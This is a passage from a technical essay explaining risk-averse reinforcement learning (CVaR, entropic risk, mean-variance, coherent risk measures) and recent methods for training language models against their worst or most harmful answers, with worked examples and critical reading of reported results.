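where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. In the usual model of human preferences, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of u over several objectives is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good enough on all of them. This assumes that people judge each property of a given answer independently.

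Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same total, because the rise from 90% to 99% is as large on the raw scale as the drop from 90% to 45%. But the balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good enough on both, about 1.8 times the other's chance of about 45%, so its total transformed reward is higher.

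Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed rewards produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. Individual answers also tended to have similar scores on the two properties, whereas the weighted sum often produced one high score and one low one. This is more direct evidence of even scores within an answer than the HealthBench averages.

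How well the transformation works depends heavily on the choice of reference answer, because u flattens quickly above that answer's score and is almost a straight line well below it. If the reference score is too low, the model stops improving early, and if it is too high, the transformation has hardly any effect. In a test on helpfulness alone, using the same reference value for every prompt gave worse results than using no transformation. The researchers could use a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness, but for helpfulness they had to estimate what a good answer from the starting model would score on each prompt.

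Because u bends each answer's scores before they are averaged across answers, it also discourages variation from one answer to the next. When Wang and colleagues trained for a single property, the transformed reward led to fewer answers with very low or very high scores. But u is still a sum of separate values, so with the same reference for both objectives it rates Alternating and All-or-nothing equally, and both below a policy that reliably scores 5 on each objective. An answer that is half bad therefore counts the same as an even chance of one that is bad throughout.

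## How does reinforcement learning penalise rare bad outcomes?

Each outcome gets one score, and a penalty on spread across outcomes changes how those scores are combined. For example, suppose two policies, Erratic and Reliable, each answer 100 questions. Erratic scores 10 on 98 of them and −90 on the other two, so its mean is 8. Reliable scores 7 every time. Training that maximises the average favours Erratic, because its three extra points on each of 98 answers outweigh its much lower scores on the other two.

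Exponential utility, the mean-variance objective and CVaR are three long-established alternatives to the average. Each can rank Reliable first, but they differ in what else they penalise and in how hard they are to optimise when an agent makes many decisions in a row.

### Exponential utility

An exponential utility function gives a score of x the utility −e^(−λx), where λ is a positive number. Each point lost hurts e^λ times as much as the point before it. To get back to the units of the score, researchers work out which certain score would have the same utility as the gamble. The answer is the entropic risk measure,

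−(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λX)]

which is the SoftMin formula with outcomes in place of objectives. At λ = 0.01, a score of −90 weighs about 2.7 times as much inside this average as a score of 10. At λ = 0.1 it weighs about 22,000 times as much.

Like SoftMin, the measure is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance when λ is small, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023). Erratic has a variance of 196, which gives these values:

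| λ | Entropic value of Erratic | Mean − (λ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| 0.01 | 6.62 | 7.02 |
| 0.1 | −50.9 | −1.8 |

Reliable is worth 7 at every λ. At λ = 0.01, the approximation ranks Erratic slightly above Reliable, but the exact formula ranks Reliable higher. They disagree because the exponential depends on the whole shape of the distribution, and Erratic's is very lopsided. In the table, a tenfold increase in λ moves Erratic's value from slightly below Reliable's to more than halfway towards Erratic's worst score.

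In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) applied this kind of utility to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A risk-neutral agent can find its best policy by working backwards from the end. The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the average value of the states that might follow, a rule known as the Bellman equation. The agent can ignore the reward it has already collected, because that adds the same amount to every option.

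Most other utility functions break this rule, but the exponential keeps a version of it. Since e^(−λ(a + b)) equals e^(−λa) times e^(−λb), past reward multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same factor, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. Howard and Matheson could therefore use adapted forms of the ordinary methods. The drawback is that the agent's attitude to risk can't change as it collects reward, so an agent with 1,000 points turns down the same gambles as an agent with none.

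### Mean minus variance

The mean-variance objective is

E[X] − c Var(X)

where c sets the price of variance. Markowitz introduced it to finance in 1952 as a way of choosing investments. At c = 0.01, Erratic is worth 8 − 1.96 = 6.04 and Reliable is still worth 7.

This objective penalises variation in outcomes, whether the unusual outcomes are bad or good. Suppose a third policy scores 7 on 98 answers and 107 on the other two. It never does worse than Reliable, and its mean is 9. But its variance is also 196, so at c = 0.02 its value under the objective is only 5.08, which is lower than Reliable's. Few people who worry about rare bad outcomes would want to penalise rare good ones as well.

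When rewards add up over several steps, penalising variance can make an agent turn down reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a game in which the agent can either decline to play and earn nothing, or accept a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. If the variance of its total must be zero, the agent can still earn 1 every time by accepting the flip and taking the second point only when the flip gave 0. It therefore refuses an available point after a lucky flip. An agent that can't see the result of the flip has to decline the game and earn nothing. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision-maker with this objective may actively seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards.

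Randomising can also help when variance is limited, though it never helps a fully informed agent that only maximises an average. For example, suppose the variance limit is 0.5, one action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives a reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Always choosing the second action would exceed the limit, but choosing it at random a quarter of the time keeps the variance to about 0.44 and gives an average reward of 0.25.

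#### Why planning with variance is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard. A fast method for every such problem would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof uses only a coin toss and a list of whole numbers, say 3, 4, 5 and 6. On heads the game ends with a total of 0, and on tails the agent goes through the list, adding or subtracting each number. The variance is zero only if the total on tails is also 0, so the agent must split the list into two groups with equal sums, such as 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. This is easy with four numbers, but splitting a long list of large numbers is a classic NP-hard problem.

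Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms for policies that can use the reward collected so far. Their running time grows with the size of the rewards, which is acceptable when the rewards are small whole numbers. The problem is NP-hard even with such rewards if policies can use only the current state.

Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reported that there was still no efficient approach for total reward over a fixed number of steps, and proposed an algorithm. Another recent reformulation recovers the Bellman equation by treating each probability distribution over states as a single state, but there are far too many distributions to compute with. New algorithms may well do better on typical problems, but the hardness proof means that none can be fast on every problem unless P = NP.

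### The average of the worst outcomes

CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes, so unusually good outcomes don't affect it. At α = 0.05, the worst five of Erratic's 100 answers are the two that scored −90 and three that scored 10. Their average is (−180 + 30)/5 = −30. Reliable's CVaR is 7, so a designer who uses CVaR would choose Reliable, whose mean is one point lower but whose CVaR is 37 points higher.

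The preference for Reliable holds over a wide range of α. When α is at least 0.02, Erratic's CVaR is 10 − 2/α, which stays below 7 until α reaches two-thirds.

Training rarely uses the definition in this form, because sorting outcomes into the worst 5% and the rest is awkward while the policy keeps changing. Rockafellar and Uryasev turned CVaR into a maximisation. In terms of a score Z, where higher is better,

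CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − Z)₊] }

Here (η − Z)₊ is the shortfall below η, or zero if the score is above η. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret η as an amount that someone spends before knowing the result. Each point of shortfall then carries a penalty of 1/α points, or 20 points at α = 0.05.

For Erratic at η = 10, two answers in 100 fall short, each by 100 points, so the expected shortfall is 2 and the formula gives 10 − 20 × 2 = −30. At η = 0, the expected shortfall is 1.8 and the formula gives −36. At η = 20, every answer falls short, by 12 points on average, and the formula gives −220. The formula's value peaks at η = 10.

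The η at the peak is the value at risk (VaR), the score that marks the edge of the worst 5%, so finding the maximum gives both VaR and CVaR. VaR itself would be a poor guide here because it doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. Erratic's VaR is 10, higher than Reliable's 7, and would still be 10 if the two disasters scored −9,000 instead of −90. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) rejects VaR as a goal for risk-averse training for this reason, but uses it as an aid.

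Many papers use a shorter definition of CVaR, the average of all scores at or below VaR. This works for a continuous distribution but can fail otherwise. All 100 of Erratic's answers score at or below its VaR of 10, so this definition gives the plain mean, 8. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) deals with such cases, which matter because any finite sample has gaps between its scores.

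The mathematics does not determine which value of α to use. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) suggests training policies for many values of α in parallel and letting a person choose among them after seeing how each one behaves.

### Coherence, and an adversary with a limited budget

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. For scores, where higher is better, these conditions amount to the following.

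- If one policy scores at least as well as another in every outcome, its rating is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every score adds the same amount to the rating.
- Multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the rating by that number.
- The rating of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate ratings, so combining gambles never creates extra risk.

CVaR meets all four. The mean-variance objective fails the first, as the policy with the rare scores of 107 showed. VaR fails the last. Suppose each of two independent gambles has a 4% chance of losing 100 points and otherwise pays 0. Each gamble alone has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.05. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is −100.

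The entropic risk measure fails the third condition. At λ = 0.01, it values Erratic at 6.62. If every score were ten times as large, a coherent measure would give 66.2, but the entropic measure gives about −509. Some people wouldn't call this a defect, since a person may reasonably accept a bet for £1 and refuse it for £10,000. *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* works with a wider class of measures, which includes the entropic measure and doesn't require the third condition. The condition is useful for a reward model, whose scale is often arbitrary, because it ensures that a change of units doesn't alter which policy ranks highest.

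Because CVaR is coherent, it can also be interpreted as the average score after an adversary has changed the probabilities of the outcomes to make that average as low as possible. The adversary acts before the policy runs and may multiply any probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 0.05 the limit is a factor of 20, so the adversary raises the chance of Erratic's disaster from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% for the good answers. The average is 0.4 × (−90) + 0.6 × 10 = −30, as before. The adversary cannot lower Reliable's average.

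A designer who maximises CVaR is thus also protecting against having the probabilities wrong, but only up to a known factor. If Erratic's disaster happened once in 10,000 answers, the adversary could raise that only to once in 500, and CVaR would be 9.8, still above Reliable's 7. An outcome that the model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever the factor. Under the entropic risk measure, the adversary has no fixed limit but is penalised more the further it moves the probabilities from their original values.

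### When rewards arrive one step at a time

In a longer task, the score builds up over many steps, and an agent that cares about the tail of the total has to consider what it has already collected. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of investment bankers before the 2008 crash. Many had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on returns. A banker who was already losing money could earn a bonus only by taking bigger risks.

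Under CVaR, the best action in a given state can also depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. For a fixed η, maximising the formula means minimising the expected shortfall below η. Let η be 10, and suppose the agent's last decision is between 2 points for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 6. If it has collected 8 points so far, the certain option leaves no shortfall, while the flip leaves an average shortfall of 1, so it should take the 2 points. If it has collected only 4, the certain option leaves it 4 short and the flip leaves it 3 short on average, so it should flip the coin. Far below η the agent is in effect risk-neutral, so a CVaR policy is not careful at every moment.

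The usual remedy is to add the running total of reward to the state, so that the agent's decisions can depend on how much it has collected so far. This makes the Bellman equation usable again for a fixed η, and an outer search then finds the best η. However, the state space is larger, and learning is slow in the basic version because the agent gets no reward until the final step, when it receives a penalty for any shortfall.

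#### Plans that the agent later abandons

Even an agent that keeps track of its total may later prefer not to follow its own plan. Suppose the agent first flips a fair coin. On heads, it gets 10. On tails, it chooses between a certain 2 and a second coin flip that pays either 0 or 6. There are no rewards along the way, and α is 0.5.

Before the first toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the whole tails branch. In that branch, the certain option is worth 2 and the second flip averages 3, so the best plan is to flip again if the first coin lands tails. When it does land tails, the agent recalculates the CVaR of its options. The worse half of the second flip is worth 0, so the agent abandons the plan and takes the certain 2 points. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. The agent had already allowed for tails, but it switches because it now takes the worst half of the tails branch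 alone instead of the worst half of all the outcomes.

An alternative is to apply the risk measure at every stage, working backwards. This means calculating the CVaR of the tails branch first, then using that number in the calculation for the first toss. This is a nested, or dynamic, risk measure, whereas a static one is applied only to the distribution of the final total.

| Plan for tails | Static CVaR before the first toss | CVaR after tails | Nested CVaR before the first toss |
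|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flip for 0 or 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the nested measure, the agent prefers the certain 2 points both before and after the toss, so it sticks to its plan. The nested measure also restores a Bellman equation that needs no running total. But the caution compounds, because nested CVaR lets the adversary multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every stage. At α = 0.05, a particular run of three bad events can become up to 8,000 times as likely. Few people could say what a given α means for a task with hundreds of steps. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) chose the static measure partly because it is easier to interpret, and they note that nested CVaR can produce behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic.

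Exponential utility avoids the conflict as long as a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, because the static and nested versions then agree. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, brings the conflict back. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example from Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). Every second period, an agent chooses between two gambles. The bold one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the careful one pays 1 with 90% probability and 5 with 10%. The discount factor is one half per period, and λ is 1.

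A risk-neutral agent always picks the bold gamble, which has a mean of 2, compared with 1.4 for the careful gamble. With the nested measure, the agent always picks the careful gamble. With the static measure, the best plan is to be careful once and bold from then on, because discounting cuts the stakes to a quarter by the second choice, and exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral about small stakes. When the second choice arrives, however, the agent faces the same problem it faced at the start. If it solves the problem afresh at each choice, it will be careful every time.

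### Learning from a handful of bad episodes

Most reinforcement learning agents don't know the probabilities of outcomes and have to learn from experience. The common method for CVaR is a policy gradient that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. The agent runs N episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the αN episodes with the lowest total reward. Each of these episodes has the weight R − q, where R is its total reward and q is the total reward at the cutoff. These weights are never positive, so the update makes the actions in very bad episodes less likely and never directly reinforces a success.

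At α = 0.05 the algorithm throws away 95% of the episodes, so it needs roughly 20 times as many as ordinary training for the same amount of usable experience. A small batch may also not contain the bad outcome, as with RVPO's groups of answers. The same problems arise when training a language model to improve its worst answers.

The weights can also all be zero. In a batch of 100 answers from Erratic, the fifth-worst scores 10, so the two disasters each have a weight of −100 and the algorithm can learn from them. If a worse policy produced ten disasters in 100 answers, its fifth-worst answer would score −90, the same as its worst, and every weight would be zero. The algorithm would learn nothing from this policy, even though it produces disasters five times as often, because a small improvement would still leave the worst 5% of answers at −90.

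#### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this can stop training completely. In their Guarded Maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path around the guard has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

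The standard CVaR algorithm never learned the long path. At some points in training, up to half of the episodes in a batch took it, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the target nor the guard, and they all scored −32, so they had zero weight.

Larger batches make it worse. If a fraction β of episodes share the same lowest score, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n further updates is at most

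n e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With batches of 400 episodes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches estimate the edge of the tail more accurately, and an accurate estimate gives zero weights.

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first starts training at α = 1, ordinary risk-neutral learning, and gradually lowers α, so that the agent learns from successful episodes early on. The second makes training conditions more dangerous, for instance by sending the guard more often and increasing the penalty the guard imposes, and weights the episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both remedies. With the first alone it settled on the short path, and with the second alone it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

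In a driving game at α = 0.01, where the agent follows an erratic car, the combination cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR algorithm had a worse CVaR there than the risk-neutral agent, even though it optimises the tail directly. The combination's main limitation is that somebody must control the training conditions and know which ones might be dangerous. This is realistic in a simulator but much less so elsewhere.

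#### Keeping the good episodes

Mead and colleagues use every episode without needing that control. They cap each episode's total at some level C. If C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, the policy with the highest average capped total is also the best by CVaR. This follows from the formula with η, because minimising the shortfall below η is the same as maximising the average of scores capped at η. An episode that reaches the cap now gets credit for doing so, but no extra credit for exceeding it.

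Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches and never lets it fall below a minimum that the designer sets. In a version of the Guarded Maze, all six training runs with capping found the best path. Of six runs that applied a more modern optimiser only to the worst 5%, two found the best path, one took the short path and three never reached the goal. No run with the original CVaR algorithm reached the goal.

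A betting game shows a milder failure. The agent starts with 16 tokens and places six bets in a row, each time staking one of nine fractions of its tokens with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises the average return but usually loses everything. Even at α = 0.2, some policies make a profit on average across the worst 20% of outcomes, but the original CVaR algorithm learned to bet nothing. Return capping performed better.

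The results were sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes Mead and colleagues tried, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct value worked worse than setting it lower. They think a high cap draws the agent to the simpler short path before it has found the long one. In a simulated moon landing, they could choose a minimum that worked only after training a risk-neutral agent.

In 2026, Luo and Delage instead added a VaR term to the CVaR update. CVaR is the average of all the VaRs below α, and VaR, unlike static CVaR, has its own form of the Bellman equation that lets the agent learn from every episode, including the good ones. They compared their method with earlier ones on a maze, a moon landing task and a pole-balancing task, using batches of only 20 episodes. In the maze, their method reliably settled on the safe path, while return capping reached high scores but did not always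 settle there, even when given the correct cap. In the landing task, only their agent almost always avoided the side with the unpredictable reward.

It is still unknown whether the VaR update converges from an arbitrary starting point. Phasing out the VaR term towards the end of training can give the method the same convergence guarantees as the ordinary CVaR method. The trained policies also see only the current state, although the best CVaR policy generally needs the running total as well.

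These advances deal with wasted data and vanishing weights, but they have only been tested on a small scale. The hazards in the tests are also quite common. The guard appears in one episode in five, and every landing on the wrong side of the moon pad draws a random reward. Luo and Delage left out two standard simulated robots because an agent could score well by wandering around near its starting point, so it was unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. None of the methods can learn to avoid a disaster that never occurs in training. Without control over the training conditions, a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 episodes will be missing from almost every batch.

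## What happens when language models are trained against their worst answers?

In a maze or a simulated moon landing, whoever builds the task decides what is random. What counts as one outcome is less obvious with a language model, because chance enters in several places. The model samples its words, so the same prompt can get different answers. Users send different prompts. If the model uses tools such as a web browser, the same action can succeed one day and fail the next. A human rater or a judging model may also score the same answer differently on different occasions, in which case some answers get the lowest scores only by chance.

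Researchers who have trained language models against their worst answers have mostly used single replies without tools, and scoring models that give a particular answer the same score every time. Only the prompt and the sampled answer vary in these experiments, but researchers still have to choose which answers count as the worst.

### Worst for the prompt or worst overall

Suppose half of an assistant's users send a harmless question and half send a hostile one. Of 100 answers to the harmless question, 90 score 9 and 10 score 3. All 100 answers to the hostile question score 2. At α = 0.1, CVaR over all 200 answers is the average of the worst 20. These are all answers to the hostile question, so the CVaR is 2. Calculating CVaR separately for each question instead gives 3 for the harmless one and 2 for the hostile one, for an average of 2.5.

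The two measures reward different improvements:

| Change to the model | CVaR over all answers | Average of the two prompts' CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.5 |
| The ten poor answers to the harmless question now score 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Every answer to the hostile question now scores 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pooling all the answers focuses training on the prompts the model handles worst, even if its answers to them are consistent, whereas treating each prompt separately focuses training on inconsistency among answers to the same prompt. If the model always gave its most likely answer, the separate method would reduce to the plain average at every α, while pooling would still give extra weight to difficult prompts.

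Pooling also requires scores that are comparable between prompts. A reward model trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't guarantee this. Adding 5 to all its scores for one prompt would leave every predicted preference unchanged, but could move that prompt's answers out of the pooled tail. The separate version would still rank policies the same way after this change.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

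In Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes one answer to each of 128 prompts.
2. A fixed reward model scores the answers.
3. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring answers and discards the rest.
4. It updates the model on those answers with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

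With only one answer per prompt, the algorithm has to pool answers from different prompts, so it can't distinguish an answer that is unusually bad for its prompt from one that scores low because the prompt is difficult.

The algorithm reduces the number of answers it keeps as training proceeds, a schedule Chaudhary and colleagues adapted from the gradual lowering of α that helped in the Guarded Maze. For the first 30 steps, the model learns from the whole batch. The number kept then falls steadily until training is 95% complete, and stays at the level set by α for the remainder. On film reviews, α was 0.4, or 52 answers out of 128, and the algorithm was at that level only for about the last ten of its 194 steps. The model starts from a version already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that it has some successes to learn from.

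The update differs from the CVaR policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues, which never directly reinforces a success. PPO compares each answer's reward with the reward a second network predicted. An answer to a hostile prompt can have one of the lowest rewards in the batch and still become more likely, because its reward was higher than predicted. So the method probably works in part by giving the model extra practice on difficult prompts.

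The model had three tasks, each of which was to continue a piece of text in at most 48 tokens. In the first, it continued an IMDB film review and scored well if the continuation was positive, even if the opening was scathing. In the other two, it continued Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw dataset) or sentences from web pages (RealToxicityPrompts) and scored well if the continuation was not toxic. The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The table shows the average scores Chaudhary and colleagues report for the worst test prompts.

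| Method | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark, an earlier "unlearning" method | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Standard RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-Averse RLHF has the best score in every column, even though Quark used a version of GPT-2 more than six times as large. On the toxicity tasks, its lead over standard RLHF is several times the standard deviation across three training runs. Its lead of 0.72 on film reviews is less certain because the standard deviations were much larger, at 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for Risk-Averse RLHF. Prompting GPT-2 for positive sentiment changed its film-review score by only 0.01.

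However, these scores are not CVaR, because they average the model's answers to the "worst test prompts", which are those whose own text scored badly, such as review openings below −2.5. A model that usually handled these prompts well but sometimes answered very badly could still score well. The low-scoring prompts were also not rare. About 7% of the test openings scored below −2.8, so more than that fell below −2.5, and half of the prompts in both toxicity test sets were toxic.

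#### The cost to average quality

In the experiments that report averages for both methods, models trained on their worst answers scored higher on average than models trained with standard RLHF, although one would expect them to score lower. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the average score on film reviews was 1.24 under Risk-Averse RLHF and 1.01 under standard RLHF. With GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, the averages were 4.58 and 4.29, respectively. Each comparison comes from a single run.

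This is odd, because standard RLHF aims directly at the average. Its training may have stopped before it converged, or the risk-averse model may have gained reward by moving further from its starting point. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written positive reviews, gives some support to the second explanation. It was 47.4 for Risk-Averse RLHF and 44.3 for standard RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The visible drawback of risk-averse training was therefore lower fluency, and the experiments don't separate the benefit of focusing on bad answers from the benefit of simply changing the model more.

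### One model for many levels of caution

A model trained at α = 0.4 stays at α = 0.4. A company that wanted a stricter medical assistant and a looser writing assistant would have to train both. Liu and colleagues at Tulane University instead trained one model that takes α as an input, so that the user or developer can set it for each conversation. Their objective averages over prompts and over several values of α:

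E over α and prompts of [ CVaR_α of the scores of the model's answers to that prompt, given α ]

The score includes the usual penalty for drift. Here the tail is defined separately for each prompt, so training needs many answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model writes 32 answers to each of eight prompts.

The method doesn't sort these answers to find the worst ones. It uses the formula for CVaR with an adjustable threshold η, and a small network predicts η from the prompt and α. If a fraction p of the answers score at or below η, training moves the threshold in proportion to

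1 − p/α

At α = 0.1, the threshold rises if only 5% of answers fall below it and drops if 20% do, so it settles near the 10th percentile. The model then learns from every answer, as in return capping, except that each prompt has its own learned cap.

To make the model respond to α, Liu and colleagues added five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, along with a network that mixes the sets according to α. This increased the size of their smallest model by about 1%. They also tried writing α into the prompt with an explanation in English, but this gave less reliable control.

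#### Results by model size

Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used the values in between. The tasks were film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a set of harmful requests in 19 categories. For every test prompt the model wrote 64 answers, and the researchers averaged the lowest ones, which is a direct estimate of CVaR. The main comparison was with Risk-Averse RLHF models that they trained separately for each tested α. On the harmful requests, the scores were:

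| Model | α | Before training | Separate Risk-Averse RLHF model | One adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.2 | −2.83 | 8.58 | 8.54 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.8 | −2.38 | 9.21 | 9.19 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.2 | −2.78 | 8.57 | 8.61 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.8 | −2.33 | 9.35 | 9.38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.2 | −2.70 | 8.63 | 8.68 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.8 | −2.26 | 9.42 | 9.44 |

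The adjustable model matches the specialised ones to within 0.05, well inside the standard deviations of about 0.2. The setting also has an effect, since raising the smallest model's input from α = 0.16 to α = 0.46 lowered its score on harmful requests from 8.55 to 6.12, measured on the worst 20% of its answers both times.

The results by model size are suspicious. Llama is over 100 times as large as the small Pythia model and had already been trained to follow instructions, yet it starts only 0.13 points higher at α = 0.2. Liu and colleagues also tested Risk-Averse RLHF models trained at five fixed values of α, each at four test levels. On harmful requests, all 20 scores are exactly 0.05 higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter one. Independent training runs with this much random variation would hardly ever differ by a constant, so someone should reproduce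 these results before they are used as evidence that the method scales.

Liu and colleagues describe the objective of Risk-Averse RLHF as CVaR for each prompt, but they ran its published code, which pools answers across prompts. They therefore scored the older method on each prompt's worst answers, which it doesn't directly optimise. When a separate language model, Gemma 4, judged safety instead, it preferred the specialised Risk-Averse RLHF model to the adjustable one in 56.4% of comparisons on harmful requests at α = 0.2.

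The adjustment may not always be necessary. On harmful requests, the small model trained at a fixed α = 0.1 still scored 9.14 at α = 0.8, nearly as much as the model specialised for that level. On film reviews, it scored 0.79 at α = 0.8, against 0.91 for the specialist, so caution clearly reduced performance on that task. The harmful-request score measures only harm, and a model could raise it by refusing everything. A separate measure of helpfulness might have shown that caution made responses to those requests worse too.

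The failures in these tests were common. At α = 0.2, the measured tail is the worst 13 of 64 answers, and even the strictest training level covers the worst tenth of answers.

### Limiting average harm or the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, keeps helpfulness and harm apart. One model learns from human preferences how helpful an answer is, and another learns its cost, meaning how harmful it is. Training then raises the average helpfulness, minus the usual drift penalty, subject to

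E[cost] ≤ τ

This limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't restrict the tail. If nine answers have a cost of −20 and the tenth has a cost of 80, the average is −10, and the model meets a limit of −10, just as it would if every answer had a cost of −10.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, proposed Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores, pooled over prompts and answers, with that of a reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new model's harm score at every percentile would be no higher than the reference model's. For example, neither its median answer nor its 99th-percentile answer would be more harmful than the reference model's. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

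Dominance is hard to train for directly, so RAD uses a looser condition:

∫₀¹ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

The formula adds up the improvements over the reference model, and the weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution counts most. Equal weights give the average cost, and weighting only the most harmful answers gives CVaR. A smoothing technique from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another most efficiently, makes the condition usable in gradient training.

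The looseness matters because the formula ignores every part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's answers cost −20 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new model passes at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. Its average cost is −8, so Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would reject it. The left side with equal weights is always at least as large as the fall in average cost, so unweighted RAD is formally weaker than a limit on the average. CVaR weights on the worst tenth would lead RAD to reject the new model, since that tenth has only got worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the condition guarantees an improvement in the corresponding risk measure when no part of the distribution gets worse, and say that this typically nearly holds towards the end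 of training.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, using the BeaverTails dataset, in which people rated pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They set Safe RLHF's limit to −10 to match κ. The first column of results shows the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe, averaged over three runs. The second shows how often GPT-4o mini rated RAD's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

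| Method | Safe answers, BeaverTails | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win, tie, lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the algebra. CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. As theory predicts, the worst answers scored as less harmful than those under Safe RLHF, but answers scored as more harmful on average. They also scored lower for helpfulness on the reward model. With exponential weights, which rise smoothly towards the most harmful answers, helpfulness was about the same as under Safe RLHF.

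The HarmBench results are weaker evidence of a benefit. With CVaR weights, the win and loss rates vary by about seven points between runs, which is more than the difference between the two rates. Exponential weights have a clearer lead, though about half of those comparisons are ties. The counts of safe answers on BeaverTails come from the same cost model that guided training, so only HarmBench gives an independent check. The cost model classified about one answer in 14 as unsafe under Safe RLHF and one in 33 under RAD with CVaR weights.

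### Failures too rare to sample

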